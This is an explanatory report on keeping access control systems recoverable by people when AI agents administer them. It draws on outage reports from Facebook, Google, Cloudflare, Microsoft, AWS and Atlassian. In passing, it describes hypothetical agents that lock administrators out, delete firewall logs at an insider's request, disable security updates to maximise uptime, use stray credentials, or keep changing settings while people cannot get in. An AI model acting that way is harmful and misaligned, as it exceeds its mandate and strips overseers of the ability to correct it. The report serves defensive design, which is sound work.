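# Keeping access control systems recoverable by people when AI agents administer them

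## What an administering agent can change, and what it means to recover

An access control system is the set of accounts, roles, policies and sign-in services that determines who may do what to which resource on an organisation's computers. Specialists call running these systems identity and access management. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes its aim as making sure that the right users or agents have appropriate access to technology resources. People have long done this work by hand or with scripts, and AI agents now do part of it. For example, Microsoft offers an agent that reviews an organisation's sign-in policies and proposes changes.

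*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies, describes an AI agent as a system that relies on an AI model to interpret its surroundings, make decisions and act on them through software tools, without continuous human intervention. An administering agent has permission to change accounts, policies, keys or infrastructure settings. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Changing who can sign in is not such a task, so an organisation with an administering agent is already acting outside this advice. It needs to know which conditions the agent must never break so that, after a mistake, people can get back in, see what happened and restore what they lost.

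### How a system allows or refuses a request

AWS's *How IAM works*, the manual page for access control in Amazon's cloud, describes a sequence that other systems broadly share. A person, program or AI agent signs in, and the system matches the credentials to a principal, meaning any identity that can make a request. Often a separate service, called an identity provider, checks the credentials and passes on the result. The principal then sends a request, which names an action (read, create, delete) and a resource (a file, a database, another account) and includes details such as the time and the network address. The system collects the policies that apply, which are written rules about who may do what, and uses them to decide whether to allow the request. AWS distinguishes being authenticated (signed in) from being authorised (having the permissions), so a principal that has signed in can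 still be refused.

The system refuses every request unless a policy explicitly permits it. If a higher-level policy caps what anyone in the account may do, that policy must permit the request too. An explicit prohibition in any policy overrides permissions in all the others.

The last rule matters for recovery because one badly written prohibition can lock everybody out, and adding permissions will not let them back in. Somebody has to remove the prohibition, and the system has to allow that request too. AWS leaves one way around this: requests from the root user, the identity created with the account, generally succeed whatever the account's policies contain.

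Accounts, groups and roles are resources too. AWS lists more than forty actions that a principal can perform on a user account alone, including creating, updating and deleting it. The system that controls access to files therefore also controls access to the list of people who may reach them. This makes permission to change policies different in kind from permission to use data. A principal that can delete a customer file can destroy only that file, but one that can edit policies can change which later requests are allowed, both its own and other people's. It may have no right to read the payroll and still be able to add itself to the group that does. It can also remove the permissions of whoever would have corrected it. In its guidance on access control that survives disruption, Microsoft calls identity the control plane for users' access to applications. A control plane is the part of a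 computing system that people use to configure it, as opposed to the part that serves users.

### An example organisation

Suppose a firm has three human administrators, each with an account that can change anything. It also has two emergency access accounts, which belong to no particular person and which staff use only when normal administrator access fails. Microsoft recommends at least two of these "break-glass" accounts. The firm's sign-in policy lists both accounts as exclusions, so its requirements never apply to them. One administering agent, with its own account, handles routine tickets, and its role lets it edit the sign-in policy. A log store holds the audit log, the record of who changed what and when. A backup store holds a daily copy of all settings.

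On Monday the firm opens a second office, and the agent gets a ticket to add the office's network to the trusted locations in the sign-in policy. The agent sends the update, the system confirms that the agent's role permits it, and staff in the new office can sign in. If the agent mistyped the network's address, they can't sign in, and they complain. An administrator then signs in, reads the log entry and corrects the address.

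On Tuesday the agent receives a ticket to require company-managed devices for everything. It rewrites the same policy to cover all users and all resources, and drops the list of exclusions. The firm has so far enrolled only the sales team's laptops in device management, so the administrators' own machines and the spare laptop kept in a safe with the emergency credentials all fail the new check. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot sign-in problems with Conditional Access* (Conditional Access is Microsoft's term for sign-in policies) specifically warns against this setting, because an administrator without an enrolled device cannot get back in to change the policy. The administrators cannot enrol their machines, because the policy also blocks the enrolment portal. This is a circular dependency, in which repairing a system requires that same system to work.

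The agent may still have access when a policy locks people out. Microsoft notes that policies applied to users do not block service principals, the accounts software uses to sign in.

The two requests looked the same to the access control system because they had the same principal, action and resource. Only the content of the new policy differed. AWS's list of what it evaluates includes nothing that describes the state a change will leave behind. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes the same limitation in network controls, which can allow an agent to reach a payments service without specifying which payments it may make.

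Both halves of Tuesday's mistake are plausible. *Strengthen Identity Resilience* (Dadzie, 2026), a Microsoft product announcement, promotes the product with a similar scenario, in which a team doing routine maintenance unintentionally removes an exclusion group from a sign-in policy and some users can no longer sign in. The team can still sign in, and it restores the policy within minutes. Real administrators have reported being locked out themselves. *Locked out due conditional access policy* (Darshan M, 2026), posted on Microsoft's support forum on 6 March, says that a sign-in policy had shut out every top-level administrator account and that the organisation had no emergency account. A reply two weeks later reported that a Microsoft team had resolved the matter through a support ticket. In May, *Phishing-resistant MFA CA allows passkey enrollment but fails with generic WebAuthn error*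 (Larmet, 2026) described a stricter sign-in requirement for all administrator roles, after which no top-level administrator could sign in. These are two forum posts with no investigation behind them, so they cannot show how often such lockouts happen, but they do show that people can cause them without an agent.

### Authorised, reversible, recoverable by people

An invariant is a condition that must hold before and after every change, such as "at least one emergency access account can sign in and edit the sign-in policy". Tuesday's change broke that condition, which Monday's had kept. A lockout is a state in which no authorised person can use the permissions needed to repair the system. If five hundred employees cannot sign in but one administrator can still sign in and make repairs, the firm has an outage but not a lockout. Microsoft's support staff can end a lockout from outside, but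 the firm's own staff cannot repair the system until they do.

An access control system is recoverable if authorised people can return it to an acceptable state without the agent's cooperation. Microsoft's *Recoverability best practices* defines recoverability as the preparations that let an organisation return its services to a prior functioning state after an unintended change, and contrasts it with resilience, the ability to endure a disruption with little harm. That definition does not specify who restores the services, which is the detail that most needs specifying once an agent holds administrative permissions.

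People often run together three questions about a change.

A change is *authorised*, in the technical sense, if the system's policies permitted the request. Both of the agent's changes were authorised in this sense. A change can be authorised even when nobody with authority wanted the result. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and has broad write access. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

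Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, point out that permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can reverse a mistake made with it. They set three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the principal already has the access needed to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet only the first requirement. The third matters when an agent makes a policy too loose rather than too strict, because tightening the policy again does not undo what outsiders have read in the meantime.

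Recovery also depends on how a system deletes things. Microsoft's service soft-deletes users, applications and some groups, hiding them for 30 days, during which administrators can restore them. It permanently deletes other objects at once, and somebody has to rebuild them. An edit to a policy overwrites the old version immediately, with no similar period for restoring it.

Waghmare and Sufi assess reversibility for whoever makes the change, which in their study is the agent. By that standard, Tuesday's change could count as reversible, because an agent that can read the old policy in the backup store can write it back. The administrators can neither read the old policy there nor write it back, and if the ticket system uses the same sign-in, they can't send the agent a ticket either. An agent's ability to undo its own work is useful, but it doesn't let people recover access when the agent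 is faulty, switched off or under an attacker's control.

Backups have the same problem. Microsoft has a backup service in preview that copies sign-in policies and other directory objects once a day and keeps the copies for up to five days. No user or application, however privileged, can delete or alter them. But starting a recovery requires a signed-in person with one of two administrator roles, so anyone the policy blocks from signing in cannot start one.

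The answers to the three questions can differ in either direction, as four changes in the example organisation illustrate.

| Change by the agent | Do its permissions allow it? | Can anyone restore the exact earlier state? | Can people reach an acceptable state without the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the new office's network to the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes, any administrator can |
| Requires managed devices and drops the exclusions | Yes | Yes, from the backup store | No, unless the supplier steps in |
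| Permanently deletes a policy that has no backup copy | Yes | No | Yes, an administrator can write a new one |
| Permanently deletes the log store | Only if its role covers the store | No | In part: access still works, but the history is gone |

The third row shows why reversibility and recoverability should be treated as separate properties. Losing the policy means an afternoon's work. An organisation that forbade every irreversible action and allowed every reversible one would prevent that loss but allow the change in the second row, which is much worse.

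### How an agent differs from a script

Automation with administrative permissions is not new. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, note that organisations have automated their systems with code for well over a decade. A reviewer can read a script and work out which requests it may send, but an agent receives a goal, such as keeping a server's downtime low, and picks the steps itself. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that identical instructions may produce different actions on different occasions, and that an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. This makes it harder to apply the usual remedy of least privilege, under which each principal gets only the permissions its task requires. Booth and colleagues pose as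 an open question how to apply it when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, which actions the agent will need.

An agent may also act with credentials that nobody meant it to have. If it can read files and run commands, it can use a key that an administrator has left in a configuration file, and the permissions on its own account are no longer the limit of what it can do. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* observes that when an agent uses a person's credential, its actions look like that person's in every later log. Administrators who trusted such a log might suspend a colleague and leave the agent running. The six agencies therefore want each agent to be a distinct principal with its own keys.

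In other respects, agents and ordinary automation are alike. Both work faster than people can follow, and their permissions determine how far a mistake can spread. A ten-line script with the agent's role could have made Tuesday's change just as easily. The much longer record of failures in ordinary automation is therefore relevant to agents too.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Outage reports from large operators describe real systems in detail, including how people regained access to repair them. But operators choose which failures to publish, and most of those reports involve no AI. Incidents with agents are more relevant, but they are recent and few, and many accounts give only one affected party's version. Guidance from suppliers and security agencies turns a lot of experience into rules, usually without data on how well they work.

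Theory can define recoverability formally and prove that a given set of rules preserves it. Such a proof covers only the model of the system, which can omit things a real organisation has, such as a laptop kept in a safe. Some deployed systems run pre-execution checks, which test a proposed change and can refuse it before it takes effect. These systems show what is practical at scale, though each checks only the conditions its designers specified. Experiments can vary one factor at a time and count failures, but they mostly use small synthetic systems and AI models that newer ones soon replace. Surveys and field studies record how people approve and audit changes in practice, which no proof or benchmark captures, but they depend on what respondents notice and are willing to report.

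## Outage reports in which the repairers could not get in

Facebook, Google and Cloudflare have published reports on outages that resemble Tuesday's mistake at the example firm. A fault, usually from a change that looked routine, damaged something people also needed for the repair. None of the three companies attributed its outage to an AI agent. Some outages locked out the company's own engineers, and others customers who needed to change their own settings.

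### Facebook's engineers had to travel to the data centres

Facebook's data centres communicate over a private fibre-optic network that the company calls its backbone. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity instead took down all its connections, Facebook reported the next day. A company tool that audits such commands should have stopped this one, but a bug kept it from doing so.

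The failure then spread to DNS, the system that turns names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. Facebook runs its DNS servers in smaller facilities, which advertise their location to the rest of the internet. Engineers had set the servers to withdraw those advertisements whenever they could not reach the data centres, because that normally means a single facility has a bad connection. This works well when only one facility is affected, but when the whole backbone failed, the servers in every facility withdrew their advertisements at once. Nobody outside could find Facebook's DNS servers, although they were still running.

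Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres over the network, and the loss of DNS had broken many of the internal tools they use to investigate outages. Facebook's out-of-band network, a separate connection for reaching equipment when the main one fails, was also down. The company did not explain why, so outsiders cannot tell whether that network shared a component with the backbone or failed for some other reason.

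Facebook therefore sent people to the buildings. The company designs its data centres to be hard to enter and its routers to be hard to modify even with physical access, so staff needed extra time to activate the secure access procedures. Only then could they confirm the cause and restore the backbone. They brought services back gradually because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden rise could have endangered the electrical systems. Staff had practised restoring services in drills that take a data centre or a whole region offline, but they had never simulated losing the backbone. The outage started at about 11:39 Eastern Time and ended that evening, according to *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* in Communications of the ACM.

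Facebook acknowledged that its protection against intruders had slowed the repair, but argued that much better everyday security was "worth it" in exchange for slower recovery from an event that should be rare. This is a reasonable argument for making access slow, provided that access remains possible. Facebook's engineers could eventually open the doors and work on the routers. At the example firm, staff can take the spare laptop out of the safe, but the sign-in policy will refuse it however long they wait. Facebook also did not report how much of the outage its staff spent getting into the buildings, so outsiders cannot work out how much the extra security delayed the repair.

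Critics focused on prevention. Fred Cohen, a security researcher, told Communications of the ACM that no single act should have such consequences and that every tool has bugs, so an operator needs more than one safeguard. His objection applies even if one accepts Facebook's trade-off, because it concerns how the command got through.

Google had a similar problem two years earlier. In June 2019, maintenance automation stopped the programs that control its network in several locations at once (Google, 2019). The network became congested, and the engineers' debugging tools competed for the remaining capacity. Their backup plans included travelling to secure facilities. The engineers took 76 minutes to find the cause and halt the automation, and full service returned about four hours and 25 minutes after the outage began.

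### Google's identity service and its policy check

On 14 December 2020, people around the world could not sign in to Google's services for 47 minutes. The cause dated from October, when Google began moving its User ID Service to a new system for setting storage quotas. The service keeps an identifier for every account and handles sign-in credentials. Engineers left parts of the old quota system in place, and these wrongly reported that the service was using no storage. Once a grace period expired, the automation cut the service's quota. Google had safety checks against unintended quota changes, but SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* quotes the company as saying that they did not cover the case of a single service reporting zero load.

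The account database hit a storage limit and could no longer accept new data. According to IT World Canada, most of the data that the User ID Service read from it was out of date within minutes. For security reasons, the service rejects requests when it detects outdated data, so it rejected almost every attempt to authenticate. Some of the engineers' internal tools also failed.

*2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available* (2020), by GitLab, a software company that runs on Google's cloud, combines Google's timeline with GitLab's own. The quota fell at 11:43 UTC. Google's engineers identified the cause and a possible fix at 12:08. At 12:22 they disabled quota enforcement in one data centre, and five minutes later everywhere. Error rates were normal by 12:33. The engineers had the permissions they needed and restored access by switching off the automation. GitLab's staff had no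 equivalent option. They could not even open a support ticket, because Google's ticket system required the sign-in that had failed. They concluded that they needed a way to contact Google that did not rely on Google's services. In the forum case described earlier, Microsoft's support staff ended a lockout from outside, but an organisation can use that remedy only if it can reach the supplier without signing in.

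An access control system can also apply the wrong permissions while it is running. In March 2020 a bulk update of group memberships overloaded Google's permission service. Google (2020) reported that for about 14 hours, permissions people held through groups were out of date, at one point by as much as nine hours, while permissions granted directly to a person were unaffected. If a firm plans to add an administrator to an emergency group once trouble starts, the new permissions could take effect hours late. An account that already holds its permissions directly avoids this delay.

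Google's outage of 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, the software that checks whether each request to its cloud is authorised and within quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from an affected customer, reproduces Google's full report. On 29 May, engineers had added a new quota check to Service Control, and part of its code could not handle missing data. They released the check region by region, but the release did not expose the fault because the faulty code ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release. The check had an off switch, which Google calls a red button.

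At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy record with blank fields entered the database. Google copies this data to every region almost instantly, so the regional release gave no protection, and within seconds Service Control was reading the blank fields and crashing worldwide. Engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. They had the switch ready to roll out after about 25 minutes and finished applying it within 40. Most regions then recovered, but in one of the largest, in the central United States, the restarting programs all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. Full recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

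Google's engineers evidently could still operate the switch without going through the failing check, although Google did not describe how. Customers could not bypass the check, so their requests failed. Some also ran their monitoring on Google's cloud and could no longer monitor their own systems. Google's public status page ran on the same infrastructure, and the first notice appeared about an hour late.

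Google promised to copy such data in stages and to make Service Control "fail open", which means letting requests through when a check cannot run. This is a modest risk for a quota check, since some customers might briefly exceed their limits, but failing open on an authorisation check would admit people who should not get in. Google did not specify which checks would fail open.

### Cloudflare's customers signed in through Cloudflare's own products

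Cloudflare carries and filters web traffic for other companies, which change their settings through a website called the dashboard. On the same day as Google's outage, Cloudflare's Workers KV storage service failed. Many of its other products read their settings and users' identities from Workers KV. Hartman and Desai (2025) explained in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* that part of Workers KV's central data store ran on another company's cloud, which had an outage. Cloudflare had recently removed one storage provider while rebuilding the service, which left a gap in the service's redundancy.

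Customers had three ways to sign in to the dashboard, and all of them failed:

- Signing in with a password required Turnstile, Cloudflare's test of whether a visitor is human, which relied on Workers KV.
- Signing in with a Google account relied on Workers KV directly.
- Single sign-on, in which an employer's identity provider vouches for the user, went through Cloudflare Access, which also relied on Workers KV.

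Most customers who had already signed in lost their sessions too. The three options on the login page would have looked independent. An administrator checking for backup routes would have had to trace each one to the storage service to discover that they all depended on it.

Cloudflare also sells Access to other companies, which use it to control who reaches their internal applications. During the outage, Access refused every login that depended on a person's identity, because Cloudflare designed it to fail closed. Logins by service token, a credential meant for software, kept working. Cloudflare's API, which programs use to change settings, also kept working. An administering agent with a suitable token could have kept changing a customer's settings while the customer's administrators could not sign in. Administrators with an API token could have used the same route, so the simplest protection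 against this outage was to store one somewhere safe in advance.

The outage also disabled an emergency control. WARP, the program that connects employees' devices to Cloudflare's network, has an override for disconnecting devices in an emergency. Traffic from many of these devices was failing because Cloudflare could not apply its usual security rules. The override also relied on Workers KV, so it was unavailable when customers had most reason to use it. Administrators who were already working on servers through Access could continue, but where they had turned on command logging, the system failed to save the logs, so part of the audit record was lost.

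Cloudflare's engineers began looking for an alternative data store at 18:43 UTC, 51 minutes after the first failures. They were still working on it when the outside provider's storage began to recover at 20:23. Restoring people's access depended mostly on that provider, which Cloudflare did not control. According to Hartman and Desai, the outage lasted two hours and 28 minutes.

Five months later, Turnstile again stopped customers from signing in, for a different reason. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions. Engineers wanted each database query to run under its user's account so that they could apply limits and permissions more precisely. At 11:05 UTC they began giving users explicit access to some underlying tables that they could already reach indirectly. An automated query that built a file for Cloudflare's bot detection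 every few minutes had been written on the assumption that only one set of tables would be visible. Now that two were visible, the file more than doubled in size. The software that handles customers' traffic accepted at most 200 entries in this file and crashed when it received more.

The permission change removed no one's permissions, so a check that administrators would keep theirs would have correctly approved it. The change caused harm through a program that depended on what was visible to one database account.

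Diagnosis was slow partly because the failure was intermittent. Engineers were updating the database gradually, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database produced it, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which the company hosts elsewhere, happened to go down at the same time. This and the odd pattern of errors led the team to suspect an attack.

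Most customers who were not already signed in could not reach the dashboard from 11:30 to 13:10. New logins through Access also failed, while existing sessions continued. At 13:05 engineers switched Workers KV and Access to an older version of the traffic software, on which the bad file did less damage, and dashboard logins soon recovered. At 14:24 they stopped distributing new files, and by 14:30 they had put an old, correct one in place everywhere. So many people then tried to sign in that they overloaded the dashboard, and customers had trouble with it again from 14:40 to 15:30. All services were normal by 17:06.

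### What Cloudflare has changed

Prince described how customers lost access but did not mention any trouble with staff access. A month later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing further outages, disclosed that the company's security systems had kept team members from the tools they needed, both in November and during a shorter outage on 5 December that hit 28 per cent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Circular dependencies also slowed the repair, because some internal systems were unavailable. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so a failure across its network can disable the tools needed to repair it.

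In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had finished its work on emergency access. Before the work began, only a handful of people could use the company's emergency access procedures, and those procedures gave access to few tools. Engineers listed the tools they would need to observe, debug and change the system during an outage, and built backup ways of authorising staff for 18 key services. On 7 April 2026 more than 200 employees practised using them. Cloudflare did not publish how long the employees took to get in or how many failed.

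The company also now releases most internal configuration changes in stages, with automatic monitoring and reversal. If a program receives a file it cannot read, it keeps the last version that worked. Had this rule applied in November, the traffic software would have rejected the oversized file and kept using the previous one. An organisation can adopt the rule without predicting which change will go wrong, but it does not protect against a readable file that contains a bad policy.

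The improvement is harder to judge for customers. In December Cloudflare promised to remove circular dependencies for customers as well as staff, and gave the use of Turnstile on the login page as an example. Its account of the finished work describes the new staff routes in some detail but does not mention Turnstile or the login page. Until Cloudflare clarifies this, a cautious customer should assume that the dashboard can become unreachable again and keep an API token in case it does.

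### Comparing the five outages

| Outage | Trigger | Repair path that failed | Path that survived | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, December 2020 | Automation cut the identity service's storage quota | Some internal tools; customers' route to support | Engineers could still disable quota enforcement | 47 minutes |
| Facebook, October 2021 | A maintenance command cut the backbone | Remote access, the out-of-band network, many internal tools | Staff on site | Late morning until evening |
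| Google, June 2025 | A policy record had blank fields | Customers' requests to the cloud; some of their monitoring | A prepared off switch | 40 minutes to apply the switch; up to 2 h 40 min in one region |
| Cloudflare, June 2025 | An outside storage provider failed | All three dashboard logins; the WARP emergency override | The API and service tokens | 2 h 28 min |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A database permission change produced an oversized file | Most new dashboard logins; some staff repair tools | Existing sessions, API tokens, an older version of the traffic software | 3 h until most traffic recovered; 5 h 38 min in all |

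In four of the five cases, a circular dependency blocked somebody's repair, even though the people affected in each had more than one route in principle. The exception was Google's outage of June 2025, when the engineers kept control throughout and only customers were stuck. Most of the routes that still worked were ordinary ones, such as a building somebody could drive to, a switch, or a session that was already open. Google had built its switch at the same time as the code it controlled, two weeks before anyone needed it.

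Safeguards contributed to several of the failures. Facebook's audit tool missed the command it was meant to catch, and Google's checks on quota changes did not cover a report of zero. A safeguard can also block a repair. In October 2026 one of Google's London data centres lost its electricity supply. According to Google (2026), a controller did not start the generators because it treated a voltage reading from a disconnected cable as proof that power was available. When staff tried to transfer the load remotely, the controller blocked the transfer because of the same reading. They had to switch the site to a standby supply instead, and the batteries ran out before they had finished. This fault was electrical and did not involve permissions, but a faulty check on an agent's changes can also stop people's repairs if those repairs have to pass it.

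### How far outage reports can be trusted

One well-documented outage is enough to show that a particular backup route can fail together with the system it backs up. Cloudflare's customers, for example, had three logins that relied on the same storage service. We can't tell from these reports how often such failures happen.

Companies write these reports and choose what to include. Cloudflare took a month to disclose that its staff had struggled to reach their own tools in November, and anyone who read only Prince's account would have classed that outage as a problem only for customers. Facebook declined to tell Communications of the ACM anything about the audit tool beyond its published account. Details also change between versions. Google (2025) first blamed the June outage on an invalid automated quota update, while its full report described a policy change with blank fields and did not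 repeat that the change was automated. Cloudflare's December plan put the November failure at about two hours and ten minutes, but Prince's timeline shows three hours between the first errors and the correct file.

Operators mostly publish reports on severe outages, so the public seldom hears about an administrator who gets in with an emergency account and fixes a bad policy in five minutes. The published cases therefore over-represent backup routes that failed, and nobody can use them to estimate how often such routes work. The cases are also not fully independent. Hartman and Desai did not name the outside provider whose storage failed on 12 June 2025, but SiliconANGLE (2025) linked Cloudflare's trouble that day to Google's outage, so two rows of the table probably share one cause.

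The reports also have no comparison group. Facebook plausibly credited its drills for the smooth return of its services, but it had no similar outage without drills to compare. Google's engineers applied their switch in 40 minutes and Facebook's needed most of a day, but the two faults differed in too many ways for the gap to show how much a switch helps. Cloudflare's statement that its new measures would have avoided the 2025 outages also lacks a comparison. It is probably right about the oversized file, because the mechanism is simple, but whether the 18 backup routes will shorten an outage cannot be tested until another one happens.

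These companies also own their buildings and employ hundreds of engineers. A firm that rents its access control system from a supplier cannot send engineers to a router in a data centre, as Facebook did. It has to call the supplier's support desk, and GitLab's experience shows that even this can require a working login. The automation in these outages was also narrow. Once Google's engineers had disabled quota enforcement, it stayed off. An AI agent administering access control might keep making changes while people were still looking for a way in, which did not happen in any of these outages.

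## Outage reports in which automation deleted what was needed

In the outages above, the things people needed for a repair mostly still existed but were hard to reach. Automation can also delete them. Large operators run scheduled jobs that remove old keys, outdated settings and closed accounts, and these jobs sometimes remove something still in use. AI agents have made destructive deletions too, but ordinary software, or people using it, made all the deletions described here.

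### The signing key that Microsoft meant to keep

Azure Active Directory, now called Microsoft Entra ID, is Microsoft's identity provider. When someone signs in, it issues a token, which is a digital statement of who the person is, and signs the token with a secret key. Applications check the signature against a list of public keys that Microsoft publishes and accept the token only if the matching key is on the list.

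An automated job at Microsoft removes signing keys from a list of trusted keys once they are no longer in use. In early 2021, engineers had marked one key "retain" for longer than usual because a migration between clouds still needed it. According to Microsoft's *Preliminary RCA* (2021), a bug made the job ignore the mark and remove the key. From 19:00 UTC on 15 March, applications picked up the new list and stopped accepting tokens signed with that key. People lost access to Teams, Exchange and the portal where administrators manage Azure.

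Engineers took about two hours to undo the deletion, putting the old list back at 21:05. The outage continued because each application kept its own copy of the list and refreshed it on its own schedule. Some storage resources were still using outdated copies the next morning, so Microsoft pushed an update that forced them to refresh. It declared the problem over at 09:25, about twelve hours after engineers had restored the list.

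Microsoft had been building two safeguards that might have helped. One was a backup authentication service, but it only issued tokens. Applications still had to check those tokens against the published list of keys, so the backup failed along with the main service. The other was a more cautious process for releasing changes, promised after an outage the previous September. It already covered adding a key and was due to cover removing one by the middle of 2021. For availability, removal should have come first, because removing a key invalidates every token it signed, while adding one leaves existing tokens valid.

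### AWS and the race between checking and deleting

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, and AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records to spread DynamoDB's traffic over its equipment. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the two programs that maintain these records. The Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the equipment that should receive traffic. The Enactor applies the plan to each of DynamoDB's DNS names in turn. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor so the work continues if one fails.

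An Enactor checks once, before it starts applying a plan, that the plan is newer than the one already applied. When it finishes, it deletes plans that are many generations older than the one it just applied. On the night of 19 October 2025, one Enactor was unusually slow, and the two routines interfered with each other. The plan numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in force at DynamoDB's main name |
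|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 10 is newer than plan 9, and starts | Idle | 9 |
| 2 | Keeps retrying at other names | Checks that plan 50 is newer, and applies it everywhere | 50 |
| 3 | Still retrying | Starts its clean-up of plans much older than 50 | 50 |
| 4 | Reaches the main name and writes plan 10 over plan 50 | Clean-up still running | 10 |
| 5 | Carries on | Deletes plan 10 because of its age | None |

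The slow Enactor's check was correct at step 1 but out of date by step 4. The clean-up deleted plans based only on their age, which normally works because a plan that old is no longer in use anywhere. AWS had protected each write, so that two Enactors could not leave a mixture of plans at one name, but nothing protected the interval between a check and the action that relied on it. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process acts first.

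Repeating the check just before deleting would shorten the interval without closing it, since the slow Enactor could still write plan 10 between the check and the deletion. The check has to be part of the operation itself. The system could block the deletion of a plan that is in force at that instant, or block the writing of a plan over a newer one. In this sequence either rule would have kept DynamoDB's name working. Younas (2025) modelled a simplified version of the race in Spin, a program that searches through the possible orderings of concurrent steps, but acknowledged that knowing what had gone wrong helped. The real sequence was more complicated. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a write-up of a talk by Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team, describes a race among three Enactors, with unusual delays in acquiring the locks meant to keep them apart.

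At 23:48 Pacific time, DynamoDB's main DNS name stopped resolving to any address. The newest plan should still have existed, because the clean-up removed only much older ones, but no Enactor could apply another plan while the active one was missing. AWS had designed the Enactor with few dependencies so that it could help recovery "in any scenario", but people had to repair this failure by hand. They found the cause at 00:38. By 01:15, temporary fixes had restored some internal tools they needed to finish the repair, and by 02:25 all the DNS records were back.

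The ability to start new virtual servers took much longer to restore. The software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and overloaded itself trying to reconnect to them all at once. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers experimented cautiously before limiting new work and restarting selected machines. Full service returned at 13:50.

Customers who signed in to the AWS console with ordinary user accounts had trouble until 01:25. The root user, which can get around a bad policy, was also unreliable because people using it got errors in regions outside Northern Virginia. Customers could not open a support case until 02:40. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but it turned legitimate users away because a system that looks up account details was returning invalid responses. AWS had built a bypass for failures of that system,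 but only for cases where it did not respond at all.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race.

### A clean-up task that asked for the wrong list

Cloudflare's plan to prevent further outages after 2025 included replacing risky manual work with automation, and part of that automation caused an outage on 20 February 2026. Some customers bring their own ranges of internet addresses, called prefixes, which Cloudflare announces to the rest of the internet. Staff used to remove prefixes by hand when customers asked. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explained in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that a new task was supposed to fetch and remove the prefixes awaiting deletion. The task sent the filter's name, "pending_delete", without a value. The server treated the empty value as no filter and returned every prefix, and the task began deleting them.

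Cloudflare's automated task ran for 50 minutes and removed about 1,100 of 4,306 customer prefixes before an engineer stopped it. Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would take to remove a prefix, but not the task running on its own.

Customers' recovery time depended on how much the task had removed. Most had lost only the announcement of their addresses and could switch it back on in the dashboard. For about 300 prefixes, the task had also deleted the settings linking the addresses to Cloudflare's products. Customers could not restore these from the dashboard, so engineers had to send the settings to every machine at the edge of the network. Laravel (2026), whose hosting service was offline for about three and a quarter hours, tried the dashboard and found its prefixes locked until Cloudflare intervened. Tuber and Trumic put the whole incident at six hours and seven minutes, although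 their timeline, from 17:56 to 23:03, comes to an hour less.

In *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, Hochstein (2026) argues that clean-up is inherently dangerous because people are rarely certain that something is unused, but that never cleaning up is risky too. For example, someone might steal an old key that was never deleted. Hochstein also notes that Cloudflare was already building a way to return quickly to an earlier state but had not finished it. Microsoft was in the same position in 2021.

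### Atlassian's sites and UniSuper's private cloud

On 5 April 2022 Atlassian, which makes the workplace tools Jira and Confluence, deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes. A site contains everything a customer has with the company, including its users, groups and permissions. According to Atlassian (2022), engineers had meant to remove an obsolete add-on, but the team that requested the deletion supplied identifiers for whole sites instead of for the add-on. The deletion interface accepted both kinds of identifier and gave no warning of whether it would delete a site or an add-on.

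Reviewers had checked how the script called the interface but not the identifiers. Testing could not expose the mistake because those identifiers did not exist in the test environment. Atlassian first ran the script successfully on 30 real sites, but it used a list compiled before the misunderstanding, so the trial tested the script and not the list the engineers used next.

The deletion hit 775 customers. They lost Jira and Confluence, as well as Opsgenie and Statuspage, which companies use to alert their engineers and inform their users during an outage. Customers could not use the normal support form because it required a login and a valid site address. The deletion also removed the contact details of each site's administrators, so Atlassian could not easily reach customers and spent days rebuilding a contact list from billing systems and old support tickets.

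The backups survived. Atlassian keeps unalterable copies for 30 days and can restore a data store to any moment in that period. But each store holds many customers' data, so restoring a whole store to the previous day would have overwritten the work of unaffected customers. Engineers had to extract each deleted customer's data and put it back into a live system.

Atlassian's first method created a new site for each deleted one. Each new site had a new identifier, but many systems had stored the old one, so staff had to replace it throughout the customer's data. The method took about 70 steps and 48 hours for a batch of sites, and would have taken three weeks for all of them. The second method re-created the deleted records under their old identifiers, which cut the work to about 30 steps and 12 hours per site. Atlassian used it for 771 of the 883 sites. The last customers regained access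 on 18 April, and customers lost at most the five minutes of data before the deletion.

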